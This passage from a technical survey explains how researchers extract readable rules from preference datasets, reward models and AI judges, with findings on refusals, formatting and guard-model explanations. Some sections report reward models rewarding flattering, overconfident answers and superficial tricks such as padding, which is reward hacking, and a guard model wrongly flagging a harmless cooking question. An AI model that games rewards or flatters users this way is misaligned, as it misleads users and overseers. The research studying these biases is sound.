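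That understates the effect in the pairs where the feature appears. The feature is zero in 84% of pairs, so its standard deviation is small and a typical non-zero value is about 2.5 standard deviations. Moving the prose from answer B to answer A therefore shifts the feature by about five standard deviations and lowers A's chance of winning from roughly 72% to 28%. Movva and colleagues estimate this difference directly and call it the change in *win rate*. For prose in Community Alignment it is −48 percentage points, close to the 44-point drop from the rough calculation.

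### What a dataset can measure

The first two steps need no labels, so even before anyone has judged an answer, they can show which preferences a dataset could reveal. Movva and colleagues call the features found at this stage *measurable preferences*, and those that later predict the labels *expressed preferences*. If both answers in every pair are secular, no number of annotators could show whether people would have liked a religious one.

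*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a practical problem. In its example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and some people would want an answer that affirms their faith while others would want a secular one. The researchers had 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose between answers written to express different values, and gave the same prompts to 21 language models. People's choices varied widely within every country. The models' English answers nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preference scores.

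Drawing more answers from the same models does little to help. Only 15% of sets of four answers drawn independently from one model included at least one that expressed traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They used this kind of request to build Community Alignment. PRISM, the earlier collection about controversial subjects, used opening answers drawn independently from 21 models.

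Annotators for both datasets were told to start conversations about values, yet WIMHF finds different features in the two. In PRISM, the answers differ mainly in whether and how the model engages. For example, only one of the two answers may give substantive information about abortion, mention being an AI, or consist of just "yes". In Community Alignment, the answers differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, appeal to tradition, or bring up community ties. We can therefore learn from PRISM how people want a model to handle a sensitive question, but much less about which values they want an answer to express. This difference between the datasets probably comes from how the answers were produced, although the prompts also differ. A developer could use WIMHF to check how a sample of answers differ before paying for labels.

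### What annotators reward

Movva and colleagues applied WIMHF to seven datasets, after removing mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers. Embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right, so the method could not have found the rule "prefer the answer with the correct final number" in the problem about Jane's apples.

| Dataset | The answer... | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
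|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | asserts definite opinions | −8 | 22% |
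| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of a list | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request | −34 | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | is short and minimal | −34 | 42% |

A change of −31 points means that, between answers of equal length, the one that refuses wins about 35 times in 100 and the other 65 times. Multiplying each change by the value in the last column gives a rough counterpart to the *strength* measure in Feedback Forensics. The result is about 0.09 for formatting in LMArena and −0.05 for refusals. Refusing changes an answer's chance of winning more than formatting does, but formatting affects more of the labels.

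The LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature typically contain one answer that rightly refuses a toxic request and another that complies, and visitors overwhelmingly chose the second. This is a concern for training models on LMArena data. Answers without sexual descriptions or role play also had a win rate 14 points lower, and this did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. Annotators for HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety research, had the opposite preference. Movva and colleagues later reversed the labels on some LMArena pairs to make a reward model safer.

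In the PRISM results, annotators marked down both answers that refused to take any position and answers that took a firm one. They favoured a neutral tone and a neutral discussion of religion, so they wanted answers that engaged with the topic but stayed balanced, a preference that a single rule would easily miss.

Because each dataset has its own autoencoder, features from different datasets do not correspond. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers chose 12 general features and had GPT-5-mini look for them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena visitors strongly favoured an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a preference against it. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, which Community Alignment annotators disfavoured.

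The Reddit labels come from upvotes on comments, so they record what entertained or persuaded an audience as well as what helped the person asking. Developers often combine such datasets to train one model. A short list of rules inferred from the combined data could describe an average that fits none of the original groups.

### Tendencies and instructions

Inverse Constitutional AI produces instructions, while WIMHF produces measurements, such as "recommends off-the-beaten-path options: −7 points, in 13% of pairs". The sign of the points value shows whether annotators liked the feature, and its size shows how much.

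The numbers are useful when features conflict, as the rules about detail and errors did in the invented example of ten pairs. A regression that includes all the features at once resolves these conflicts by adding up the features' weights. With WIMHF's features, the regression improves on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model does.

A feature that predicts preferences can still make a bad rule. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability have a win rate 34 points lower. General hostility to the subject is unlikely to explain this, since three-quarters of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. In one pair, a user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. In another, a beginner wanted to build a website, and the losing answer began with the site's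 environmental impact. The request for "diverse values" had apparently introduced sustainability into conversations where nobody had asked about it. The rule "prefer answers that do not mention sustainability" would describe these labels well, but it would also penalise a good answer to a question about recycling.

HH-RLHF carries a similar risk, that a model could learn from its labels to sound certain about everything. Its annotators disliked responses that expressed uncertainty, perhaps because they wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible. Anyone who turns a list of tendencies into a constitution has to decide which to keep, which to reverse and which to limit to certain requests.

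Movva and colleagues also compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI, taking the top ten features or rules from each on five datasets. After controlling for length, 43 of WIMHF's 50 features were statistically significant predictors of the labels, compared with 28 of the 50 rules from Inverse Constitutional AI. On LMArena, the rules covered neither the preference for unsafe answers nor the preference for formatting. They tended to be broader, such as addressing the request "with creativity and clarity". However, 21 of the rules added information when both lists were included in the same regression, and on PKU-SafeRLHF the rules did better than WIMHF's features. It therefore seems worth running both methods on the same data.

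WIMHF uses only the answers, so it can't show that annotators want a feature for one kind of request and not for another. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, address this by grouping prompts as well. Their autoencoder works on a language model's internal activity rather than on embeddings. For each group of similar prompts, they measure how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones, and compare that difference with the one in the rest of the data. This distinguishes a dataset that rewards refusals of dangerous requests from one that rewards refusals of harmless requests for advice. In Dolci, an open dataset of preference pairs, they found that the labels for speculative physics questions favoured answers that accepted the user's premise. These conditional findings are closer to usable rules, but they are less certain because each group may contain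 only about 0.1% of the data. The conditional findings predicted how a model would change in training less well ($R^2 = 0.58$) than the same team's findings about broader groups of answers did ($R^2 = 0.9$).

Another approach starts with reasons rather than features. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model give reasons for choosing either option in a pair and condense them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. They then look for the direction in the embeddings that matches each name. For moral dilemmas, films and wines, these dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation between options. For answers from language models, they covered 6%, about a seventh of the most that the same number of directions could cover.

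Low coverage is not necessarily a fault. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably did so for its small classes, although Brown also comes first in the alphabet. A method that starts from statistical differences may list alphabetical order as a preference if it predicts enough choices. A method that starts from plausible reasons avoids this but can miss preferences that nobody would think to offer as a reason.

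*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. AI judges compare items in pairs and explain their verdicts, and a statistical model identifies which of the stated reasons account for the choices. In a controlled experiment and on real data, the method recovered features significantly better than asking a language model for them directly, even when that model was GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort.

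## How are rules extracted from a trained reward model or an AI judge?

A researcher can change one phrase in an answer and see whether a trained reward model or an AI judge changes its verdict. Researchers who study recorded human choices usually cannot run this test, because the annotators are no longer available. For example, they cannot go back to the annotators who rejected an answer suggesting second-hand outfits for a formal event and show them the same answer without the advice about sustainability.

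### Unlimited questions and graded answers

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten publicly available reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol, and there were about 128,000 or 256,000 of them, depending on the model.

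In the smallest model, "LOVE" scored 4.56 and "miracle" 3.86. The word "blacks" scored −9.25, just above "killers" and "massacres" at −9.31. Words for other identity groups also scored low, which the researchers suggest may be an accidental effect of training for harmlessness. A search through ordinary preference pairs would probably have missed this, because people rarely compare one-word answers. The rankings also differed sharply between models, even those from the same developer, so rules found for one reward model may not hold for another.

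A reward model can be queried any number of times, and it gives graded scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1.4 between two scores means that the better answer has an 80% chance of winning, while a gap of 0.4 means 60%. A label that records only which answer won would be the same in both cases. The scores are also more consistent than human labels, which may be why Sodhi and colleagues found that rubrics fitted to a reward model's verdicts were more accurate than rubrics fitted to the raw choices of its users.

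### Searching for a rubric

Sodhi and colleagues' method at OpenAI, called ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), makes direct use of the graded scores. It looks for the rubric that brings an AI judge's probabilities closest to the reward model's:

$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\ q_{\text{rubric}})\,\big]$$

For each preference pair, $p$ is the reward model's probability that answer 1 beats answer 2, and $q_{\text{rubric}}$ is the judge's probability when it has the rubric. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With only two possible outcomes, it is

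$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

If the reward model gives answer 1 an 80% chance and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.6} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.4} \approx 0.230 - 0.139 \approx 0.09$$

The divergence would be zero if the judge also gave 80%, 0.33 if it gave 40%, and 0.43 if it gave 99%. A simple count of agreements would treat 60% and 99% as equally correct and 40% as wrong. The divergence is largest at 99% because the judge then gives only 1% to a response that the reward model gives 20%. To score well, a rubric has to reproduce the reward model's probabilities as well as its preferred responses.

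A rubric is text, so an algorithm cannot improve it through small numerical adjustments, as it would a neural network's weights. ARGO therefore uses reinforcement learning to train a language model that writes rubrics, while the reward model and the judge stay fixed.

In each round of training, the writer first produces a batch of rubrics. It can use any criteria, and it usually adds a scoring scheme. The judge then uses each rubric to compare the answers in a set of training pairs, and ARGO combines the results into a score for that rubric. Next, a reinforcement-learning update makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like those that scored well. Finally, ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to include what worked and what didn't.

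Inverse Constitutional AI tests rules one at a time and then combines the best ones. ARGO tests the complete rubric, so a rubric can score well partly because it resolves conflicts between criteria correctly. But a useless criterion can survive in a good rubric, so a high score is evidence for the rubric as a whole and not for each criterion.

### What the rubrics revealed

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models trained on data from different groups of people. Population A resembles ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consists of experts who know more about OpenAI's policies.

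The top rubrics for the two models share broad criteria, such as accuracy and following instructions, but differ in emphasis. The rubric for Population A starts with relevance, followed by "concrete deliverables" such as code, lists and names, which it describes as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Accuracy comes fourth. The rubric also lists apparent biases, which a judge using it would imitate. According to this list, the reward model favours answers that accept the user's premise and confidently confirm their view, and it may penalise answers that are too cautious to guess.

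Population B's rubric puts more weight on restraint. A good answer delivers exactly what the user asked for, without a list of further options. It does not invent details or claim to have done something the AI cannot do, such as sending an email. Refusals should be under 60 words and not apologise too much. More surprisingly, an answer in the wrong language can be tolerable if it is fluent and natural.

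A model trained with Population A's reward model could learn to give confident, complete answers with errors that only a careful reader would notice. Sodhi and colleagues connect this with the excessive flattery that OpenAI had seen in a version of GPT-4o. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, so the comparison does not isolate their tastes. Population B's rubric has a category for safety, for example, perhaps only because the experts saw more dangerous requests.

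The researchers also studied reward models that score web pages, trained on people's comparisons of how pages looked. ARGO's rubrics gave the most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one pair, the reward model chose the page with the better layout even though its buttons were broken. This is not surprising given the training data, but a developer who treated the score as a general measure of web-page quality would learn from the rubric to test separately whether pages work.

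### Simpler rubrics, less explicit rules

The rubrics for Population B changed considerably during training. Those from the first 200 rounds relied on *gates* and *caps*, which limit the score of an answer that has a particular fault. For instance, an answer with an invented citation could score no more than 3, and one that ignored a required format could score no more than 4. These rules are precise but brittle. If the judge wrongly decides that an answer deserving 8 ignored the format, that answer scores at most 4 and ranks below a mediocre answer that deserved 5.

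Between rounds 200 and 599, the rubrics relied more on percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task, 20% for accuracy and 5% for safety. From round 600, most of the gates and weights disappeared, and the judge had to decide how to combine the criteria. Agreement with the reward model on unseen pairs rose sharply twice, at roughly the points where the rubrics changed style. Sodhi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the simpler scoring schemes, but the criteria changed at the same time and may explain part of it.

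The more accurate method leaves more of the decision to the judge, as in Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of overall ratings with weighted sums. A reader of one of the later rubrics can see that Population B's reward model penalises invented details, but not how much weight the model gives accuracy relative to brevity.

### Explaining one verdict at a time

ARGO looks for a complete rubric from the start. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM (2025) instead explain individual verdicts and then combine the explanations into general rules. They study guard models, AI judges that label a single text as harmful or harmless.

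Their first algorithm, CLoVE, explains each of a guard model's verdicts with reasons, or *concepts*, for both possible labels. A separate language model proposes the concepts, since a guard model often cannot explain its verdicts. In one example, the guard wrongly labels the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful.

CLoVE then uses an algorithm called LIME to estimate how much each word influenced the guard. LIME removes words from the text and records how the guard's output changes. In this example, "cut off" pushes the guard towards "harmful", while "fish" and "cooking" push it towards "harmless". Another language model checks whether these words support the proposed concepts, and CLoVE drops any concept without support. The final explanation is that the question is harmful BECAUSE of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", DESPITE the "culinary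 context" and "genuine inquiry".

The DESPITE part helps developers correct a judge because it identifies considerations that the judge overrode or ignored. If a guard flags a question about building a weapon in Minecraft despite the video-game context, the developer can see that the definition of harm needs an exception for fiction.

The check against influential words can remove a concept unrelated to the words the guard reacted to. But it would accept "distressing imagery" even if the guard reacted to "cut off" without representing anything like that concept, because the phrase and the concept are related in meaning. Gajcin and colleagues describe their concepts as sufficient to flip the verdict, but the algorithm never tests this by adding or removing a concept.

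The result also depends on the tool that finds the influential words. *From large language models to small logic programs* (Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such tools on nine datasets and found that they often disagreed strongly about which words mattered to the same model. A different tool could therefore have selected different concepts.

### Combining the explanations

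The second algorithm, GloVE, combines the explanations of many texts into one graph. Each concept is a point, and the points are grouped by whether the concept supports "harmful" or "harmless". Arrows connect the BECAUSE concepts in each explanation to its DESPITE concepts. The fish example adds four points and four arrows.

With thousands of explanations, the graph would be unreadable, so GloVE repeatedly merges similar concepts within a group. It uses embeddings to find a cluster, and a language model suggests several labels for it. A program called FactReasoner then estimates how likely it is that each concept in the cluster implies each label. GloVE chooses the label that covers the most concepts and merges only those concepts. The merged point keeps all their arrows. In the paper's example, concepts about choking and judo become "violent terminology", which scored 1.0, while the other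 two candidate labels scored 0.33 and 0.66.

Merging loses detail, and the losses can accumulate. If FactReasoner requires a probability of at least 0.9 at each merge, ten successive merges multiply the guarantee by $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. A broad final label may therefore be only loosely connected to the original concepts.

Finally, GloVE reads rules from the arrows. One might be "harmful IF violent terminology DESPITE culinary context". GloVE applies this rule only to texts that contain the IF concept *and* at least one of the DESPITE concepts, whereas in ordinary English it would mean that violent terminology is harmful even in a conversation about cooking. A violent text with none of the DESPITE concepts would therefore need another rule to flag it. The graph can also contain arrows in the other direction, from texts that the guard allowed, and these produce rules such as "harmless IF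 culinary context DESPITE violent terminology". Both rules would apply to the question about fish and give opposite verdicts.

### How well the rules match two guard models

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two guard models, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard. They measured *fidelity*, here the share of texts on which the rules and the guard gave the same verdict. They compared GloVE with GELPE, a method Agiollo and colleagues developed for text classifiers.

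GELPE produces rules about words rather than concepts. It collects the words that influenced a model's verdicts and records which of them each text contains. It then fits a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to the model's verdicts. Each path through the tree becomes a rule, such as "harmful if the text contains *kill* but not *process*". Such a rule takes very little computing power to apply, and anyone can check it by searching for the words, whereas deciding whether a text contains "violent terminology" requires judgment. But a rule about *kill* does not cover *murder*, and it may wrongly flag harmless uses of *kill* that did not appear in the texts used to fit the tree.

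| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

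For Granite Guardian, GloVE did better than GELPE on six datasets and tied with it on BeaverTails. For Llama Guard, GELPE did better on five datasets and GloVE only on SafeRLHF, and they tied again on BeaverTails.

The highest scores are the least informative because they come from the first three datasets, which consist mostly of harmful requests. On those datasets, a single rule that flagged every text would match a good guard almost all the time. On the other four datasets, GloVE's average fidelity is 0.78 for Granite Guardian and 0.65 for Llama Guard, while GELPE's averages are 0.63 and 0.66, respectively.

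GloVE looks better on a second measure, the F1 score, which ignores texts that both the rules and the guard consider harmless. On XSTest with Llama Guard, GELPE has a fidelity of 0.63 but an F1 score of only 0.08, so its words missed nearly everything the guard flagged. Its fidelity can still be this high because labelling most texts harmless matches many of the guard's verdicts. GloVE has an F1 score of 0.66, so its concepts find many of the texts that the guard considers harmful.

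The weakest result is GloVE's 0.57 on OpenAIMod with Llama Guard. The rules described Llama Guard poorly but detected harm better than it did, matching the dataset's own harm labels six percentage points more often.

The robustness tests have a similar problem. When Gajcin and colleagues added unrelated material before and after the OpenAIMod texts, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by four. They count this in favour of the rules, and it would be an advantage if the rules were to replace Granite Guardian. As an explanation of its behaviour, though, the rules leave out something important, because a reader would not learn from them that padding can change its verdict.

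### What the checking adds

To test whether FactReasoner helps, Gajcin and colleagues ran GloVE again without it. With Granite Guardian, fidelity fell from 0.88 to 0.05 on AgentHarm and from 0.99 to 0 on SimpleSafetyTests. With Llama Guard, it fell from 0.77 to 0.32 on SafeRLHF. Merging concepts without checking the labels can therefore greatly reduce the rules' fidelity.

Other results are less clear. Fidelity for Granite Guardian rose from 0.93 to 1.0 on HarmBench when the researchers removed the check, although they write that it fell on every dataset. The full version's scores also differ from those in the main experiment, by as much as 0.09 for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod. Differences of a few hundredths, such as a fall from 0.74 to 0.72 on the same dataset, probably mean little.

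With Llama Guard on OpenAIMod, removing the check raised fidelity from 0.56 to 0.73 but reduced the F1 score from 0.60 to zero, which means the unchecked rules flagged none of the texts that the guard flagged. The guard must have labelled at least 73% of the texts harmless, so an empty list of rules, which never flags anything, would have had higher fidelity than GloVE's checked rules. Reports of a rule set's fidelity should therefore compare it with the fidelity of a constant verdict.

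### Changing the answer to test the explanation

CLoVE checks its concepts against influential words. A more direct test is to change the behaviour named in an explanation and have the model rescore the answer.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to train a small language model to explain a reward model's scores. Given two answers, the explainer proposes behaviours that might account for the difference in their scores. Another language model adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. A behaviour passes if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training then makes the explainer more likely to propose behaviours that pass.

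On three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainers' proposals passed, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's and 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the trained explainers' explanations failed, though some failures may be due to the editor, since adding a friendly remark can also make an answer wordier. Yet the same explanations correctly predicted the reward model's preferred answer in 82% to 92% of cases, so many of them seem to predict the winner without being faithful.

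From only 50 pairs of answers, the method also produced a list of six suspect preferences of a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, polished language, repeating the user's context and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty. He and colleagues illustrate these with the answer "You can expect around 70% accuracy". Changing "can" to "should", or adding a claim of "80–90% confidence", makes the answer more assertive without making it more informative.

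The researchers then inserted these behaviours into losing answers and trained the reward model on the edited pairs. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial tricks fool reward models, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so only 2.5 of the 8.5 points depended on knowing the suspect preferences.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) uses a language model to propose possible biases and refine them repeatedly. The paper found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content. A language model asked only once why an answer won would be unlikely to suggest the spacing.

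### Readable or predictive

Wedgwood and colleagues apply the statistical approach from the previous section to AI judges. They had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash judge 27,734 pairs of answers from three datasets. Since each judge labelled all the pairs, the researchers could combine the datasets and learn one set of features without mixing different annotators' preferences.

The researchers measured how well the features predicted a judge's choices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sparse autoencoder's features, 18 of which had usable names, scored 0.61 to 0.66. Features taken from inside a network trained to predict the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of them had usable names. Much of what predicts an AI judge's choices therefore seems hard to put into a short phrase, at least with these methods.

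The named features still show where AI judges differ from people. All three judges favoured answers with concrete structures and measurable processes, while people preferred flexibility and openness to uncertainty. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked down answers that expressed a personal stance without mentioning the limits of AI. On legal questions from Reddit, users liked advice that pointed to outside resources or suggested acting for oneself, while GPT-5.1 favoured more cautious advice. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on only about 30% of pairs from the site's legal and academic forums, whereas AI judges and people agreed on roughly 70% of pairs in the general datasets.

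### What each method needs and produces

All of these methods can work without access to the internals of the reward model or judge. They differ in what they need from it and in the kind of rule they produce.

| Method | Explains | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | A reward model's choices between two answers | Scores for many pairs, an AI judge, and hundreds of rounds of training for the rubric writer | One rubric for a whole domain |
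| CLoVE and GloVE | A judge's verdicts on single texts | Verdicts on the texts and on altered copies, plus language models to propose and check concepts | An explanation for each text and a set of IF-DESPITE rules |
| GELPE | A classifier's verdicts on single texts | Verdicts and a tool that finds influential words | Rules about words that run without a language model |
| RewardExplainer | The gap between a reward model's scores for two answers | Scores for edited answers and training for the explainer | Several behaviours for each pair, which can be grouped into general preferences |
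| Features from a sparse autoencoder | A judge's choices between two answers | Verdicts and embeddings | Named features with an estimated effect on the win rate |

ARGO's output is the easiest to reuse, because a developer can edit the rubric and give it back to an AI judge. Sodhi and colleagues leave open whether such edits would improve a trained model. ARGO does not explain why a particular answer won, so CLoVE or RewardExplainer would be more useful for a disputed verdict. Of the two, RewardExplainer has stronger evidence for its individual claims, because it tests them on the reward model itself. GloVE's rules can sort texts into harmful and harmless, but they cannot rank two harmless answers. In a small user study, they did not significantly improve people's ability to predict the guard's verdicts.

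A single rubric can also be too coarse for a domain that includes different kinds of work, such as sales reports and legal documents. Sodhi and colleagues suggest adding prompt-specific criteria to a shared list. In *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences*, Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart use a language model to identify concepts that distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones, then fit one regression across several domains. Their method works with choices made by people, reward models or AI judges.

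## How much of a judge's behaviour do written rules capture?

All of these methods describe a judge with a short list of rules, which may leave out much of what affects the judge's choices. Someone can prefer an answer because of one well-chosen example or reject it because of a faintly condescending phrase, and a list of ten rules is unlikely to mention either. If short lists leave out a lot, they should predict a judge's choices much worse than a neural network trained on the same choices, because the network isn't limited to criteria written in words.

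### Thirty-two features against a reward model

Movva and colleagues made this comparison for the features that WIMHF finds, using *AUC* (area under the curve). AUC is the chance that the model gives answer A a higher probability of winning in a random pair that A won than in a random pair that B won. For example, if a model gives A probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 in two pairs that A won, and 0.5 and 0.2 in two pairs that A lost, it gets three of the four possible comparisons right, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

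Across five datasets, a regression on WIMHF's 32 features had an average AUC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over random guessing, and 84% of the improvement from the full embeddings that WIMHF starts from.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
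| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On LMArena, a few features, such as formatting and refusals, predict visitors' choices almost as well as a reward model does. On HH-RLHF, the features miss most of what the reward model learned. On average, about two-thirds of the gap between the features and the reward model is already present in the full embeddings, and the rest appears when WIMHF compresses them into a short list of features. The embeddings probably leave out whether an answer suits its prompt. When Movva and colleagues added information about how each answer relates to its prompt, the embeddings' AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

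In one respect, these figures overstate how much written rules capture. The regression uses the features' numerical values, which the written names match only loosely. A person or an AI judge who had only the names would probably predict less well than the regression does.

### Labels that no rule could predict

Even a perfect description of people's preferences would not predict every label, because people disagree with each other and with themselves. Suppose that 80% of annotators would choose answer 1 in half of the pairs, that 60% would in the other half, and that one random annotator labels each pair. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match 70% of the labels on average. No judge can beat this limit, called the *noise ceiling*, without knowing who is labelling.

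When several people label the same pair, researchers can estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach in predicting human choices. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of AI-generated graphic designs, has five votes on each pair. On average, 74.1% of the voters sided with the majority. A model that guessed whenever the votes split three to two, and got every other pair right, would score 76.7%, so the paper treats any accuracy above 78% as a sign of a mistake in the test.

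A ceiling can also show that a gap comes from the model rather than from noise in people's votes. *UrbanAlign* (2026) predicts which of two street scenes people find safer, livelier or more depressing. It estimates the ceiling by splitting the voters on each pair into two random groups and comparing the groups' majorities. For safety, the groups agreed 81.6% of the time and the model matched people's choices 81.8% of the time, so it had reached the ceiling. For "depressing", the groups agreed 86.7% of the time but the model matched people's choices only 68.5% of the time, so it was missing something that people largely agreed on.

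Noise in test labels lowers a model's score more than noise in training labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on partly random labels and tested them on clean ones. When half of the training labels were random, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. If half of the test labels were random instead, the original model would appear to score about 67%.

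The clearest result on noise comes from ARGO, OpenAI's search for rubrics that imitate a reward model. Sodhi and colleagues report that rubrics fitted to the reward model's verdicts were roughly 76% accurate, against 64% for rubrics fitted to the raw choices of the same users. They suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in those choices and so gives the rubrics a cleaner target. They do not specify which labels they used to test the second set of rubrics. If they used the users' own choices, noise in the test could account for the whole difference. For example, rubrics that match the reward model 76% of the time would match users only 64% of the time if users matched the reward model 77% of the time and the errors were unrelated. If they used the reward model's verdicts for both tests, the 12-point gap is the accuracy lost by fitting rubrics to noisy choices.

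Noise cannot explain the remaining 24%, because a reward model gives the same answers the same scores every time. Except where the two scores are nearly equal, the rubrics must be missing something or the judge must be misapplying them. This consistency makes the reward model a cleaner target, but the rubrics also miss whatever it failed to learn about its users, including the tastes of a minority.

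### Rules written for each case

The main reply to the objection is that rules can differ between prompts. One test question is whether a thumb war is violent. A judge without a rubric chose an answer about armed conflict. That answer fails the first rule of a rubric written for this prompt, which is that the answer must say whether a *thumb war* is violence. Three recent systems use prompt-specific rules to different degrees.

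*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that uses rules for specific pairs of answers only as an intermediate step. A language model sees a pair with its label and writes a rubric to explain the choice. A judge then applies the rubric to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong answer, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. On human choices from the HelpSteer3 dataset, the judge eventually picks the right answer for 95.8% of pairs. This is weak evidence that the rubrics capture how people chose, because the model sees the label before writing each rubric.

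The system then chooses a varied subset of the rules. It represents each rule as an embedding and measures the variety of a set $R$ by its *coding rate*:

$$C(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\Big(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E^\top E\Big)$$

The columns of $E$ are the rules' embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of rules, and $\varepsilon$ is set to 0.5. If every embedding has length 1, a single rule has a coding rate of $\tfrac12\ln 5 \approx 0.80$. Adding a rule with the same meaning leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated one raises it to $\tfrac12\ln 9 \approx 1.10$. The system keeps adding the rule that raises the rate most and stops when new rules barely raise it. The rate measures only how different the rules are from one another, so the system relies on the earlier check to remove bad rules. After 70 pairs, about 60 rules remain, and a language model groups them under five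 themes, such as factual accuracy and clear presentation. The judge uses the same list for every prompt.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, go to the other extreme and write a separate rubric for every pair of answers. A large model first analyses each answer on whichever dimensions seem relevant, quoting the text that supports each point. It then turns the differences between the two analyses into a few rules. Liu and colleagues keep a rubric only if a judge that follows it reproduces the pair's preference label, and they train a smaller model on 3,000 of the remaining examples. In one pair, the user had asked for an executive summary of a company's website, and the losing answer was longer and broke off mid-sentence. The rubric for this pair required a summary "without being cut off mid-sentence".

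That rule is useful because hardly anyone would have written it before seeing the answers. But a model that sees both answers can pick a winner first and then write a rule to fit that verdict.

Rubric-ARM avoids this by writing the rubric from the prompt alone. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains two small models in turns, a rubric writer and a judge. While the writer is fixed, the judge receives a reward when its verdict matches the label. While the judge is fixed, the writer receives a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict. Training starts with the judge, because the writer receives no reward for a good rubric if the judge cannot apply it. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%.

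### What the headline scores compare

Each team reports that its rules beat trained reward models or judges, but the comparisons differ.

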